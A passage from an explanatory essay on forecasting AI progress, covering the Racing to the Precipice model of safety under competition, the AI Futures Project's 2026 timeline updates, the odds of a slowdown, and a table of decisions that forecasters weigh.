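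Theft could undo this advantage. A company that stole a rival's model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, would catch up at once without repeating the research.

### Racing to the precipice

Rivalry also affects how cautious a company can be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is one minus that team's s. Enmity, e, ranges from zero, where a team considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, to one, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

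Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead in capability by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is what a victory by the leader is worth to the follower. The highest level of safety at which the leader still wins is therefore:

s = Δ ÷ e

If the result is above one, the leader can take full safety precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60%, and lowering the enmity to 0.2 reduces it to zero.

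In this model, copying therefore prevents one team from pulling far ahead, but it also narrows the lead that would let that team be careful. Extra teams and more enmity between them can also increase the danger. So can better information about capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind will take more risks.

The model describes a single contest with fixed capabilities, in which teams can't make binding agreements. It can't predict the length of a pause or the date of a breakthrough. But it suggests that a technical forecast will be most accurate when rivals are close, because that is when they have the strongest reason to skip reviews and run near their maximum speed.

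### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how AI takes over coding and the choice of experiments at a leading company, and how much this speeds up further progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it to update the forecast for automated coding described earlier. In August, Lifland's median date was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. They say these forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

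One of their simpler methods shows how such a date arises. Suppose AI makes programmers twice as fast today, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. If the gain doubles every five months, and the milestone corresponds to working 20 times as fast, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

The group published much shorter forecasts three months later, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers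 without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

This conclusion comes from several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027, though adding an estimate for May 2026 makes that median later.

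The methods mostly agree, but they aren't independent, and METR's study influenced the authors most. At the bottom of METR's range for the speed-up, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The authors haven't established why their earlier model was so far off. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Stating this assumption makes the forecast clearer, but a reader who wants to know what will happen also needs to know how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last. It is unclear whether a six-week slowdown would count as substantial, or whether a compute shortage caused by local opposition to data centres would count as deliberate, since the opponents may not have intended to slow AI research.

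The chance of a slowdown depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose there is a 60% chance that such a researcher is technically possible in 2027, and that governments or companies would prevent it in 30% of those cases but would slow AI down in only 5% of the others. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 20%. The chance of the milestone arriving is 42%, which is 60% multiplied by the 70% chance that nobody prevents it when it is possible. Using the overall 80% chance of no slowdown instead would give 48%, which is too high.

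A forecast could also help to prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If people took this advice and the predicted events did not happen in 2027, that would not make the forecast wrong, but nobody could check whether it had been right. The group deals with politics separately, in scenarios such as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings based on roughly the same premises, one with a slowdown and one with a race.

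### Politics or competition?

Some writers expect politics to determine what happens to advanced AI. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence and will do the same with AI. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow progress, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

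The opposite view is that competition will keep progress close to its technical maximum. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that no company wants to slow down first, because rivals would win its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Companies could solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but Holland & Knight warns that American antitrust law may treat that as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

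Legislation also faces obstacles, because President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it. Even after their large gains in November 2026, Democrats would need the votes of at least 11 other senators and up to 40 other House members to override a veto.

Neither view fits the events of 2026 perfectly. OpenAI paused to its own disadvantage without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, which is hard to explain if competition alone determines what companies do. But the pause lasted days or weeks, and the government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. So far, a forecast based on technical limits would have lost little accuracy by ignoring these interruptions.

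That could change quickly in either direction. Leicht's argument is about who controls AI, and a government in control might speed up research to gain a military advantage, or it might agree to a long pause. According to Semafor's *View*, which compares the plan to a fairy tale, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China stop frontier development together for a couple of years.

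### A checklist for forecasters

A decision matters to a forecast if its likely effect is large compared with the forecast's existing uncertainty. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for automated coding ran from January 2027 to April 2030. An 11-day pause is less than 1% of that range, while a two-year pause is more than half of it.

The table lists the decisions to consider for different questions. The periods are rough. If research became ten times as fast, a few months could bring as much technical change as several years do now, but passing a law might take as long as before.

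| Question | Next 3 months | 3 months to 2 years | More than 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would progress accelerate with inputs fixed? | None | None | None |
| How fast will one company's models improve? | Pauses and cancelled training runs | Research's share of compute, and reviews before internal use | Data-centre limits, investment and regulation |
| When will AI reach a given milestone? | Pauses at the leading company | Pauses across the industry, and limits on internal use | Laws, treaties and the supply of chips |
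| What will customers be able to use? | Release decisions and government orders | Licensing and export controls | Who controls the most advanced AI |
| How far ahead will the leader be? | Theft, and the timing of releases | Secrecy, distillation and limits that bind only some companies | International agreements and access to chips |
| Will the process continue at all? | Emergency shutdowns | Bans on using AI for AI research | Whether bans cover every capable developer |
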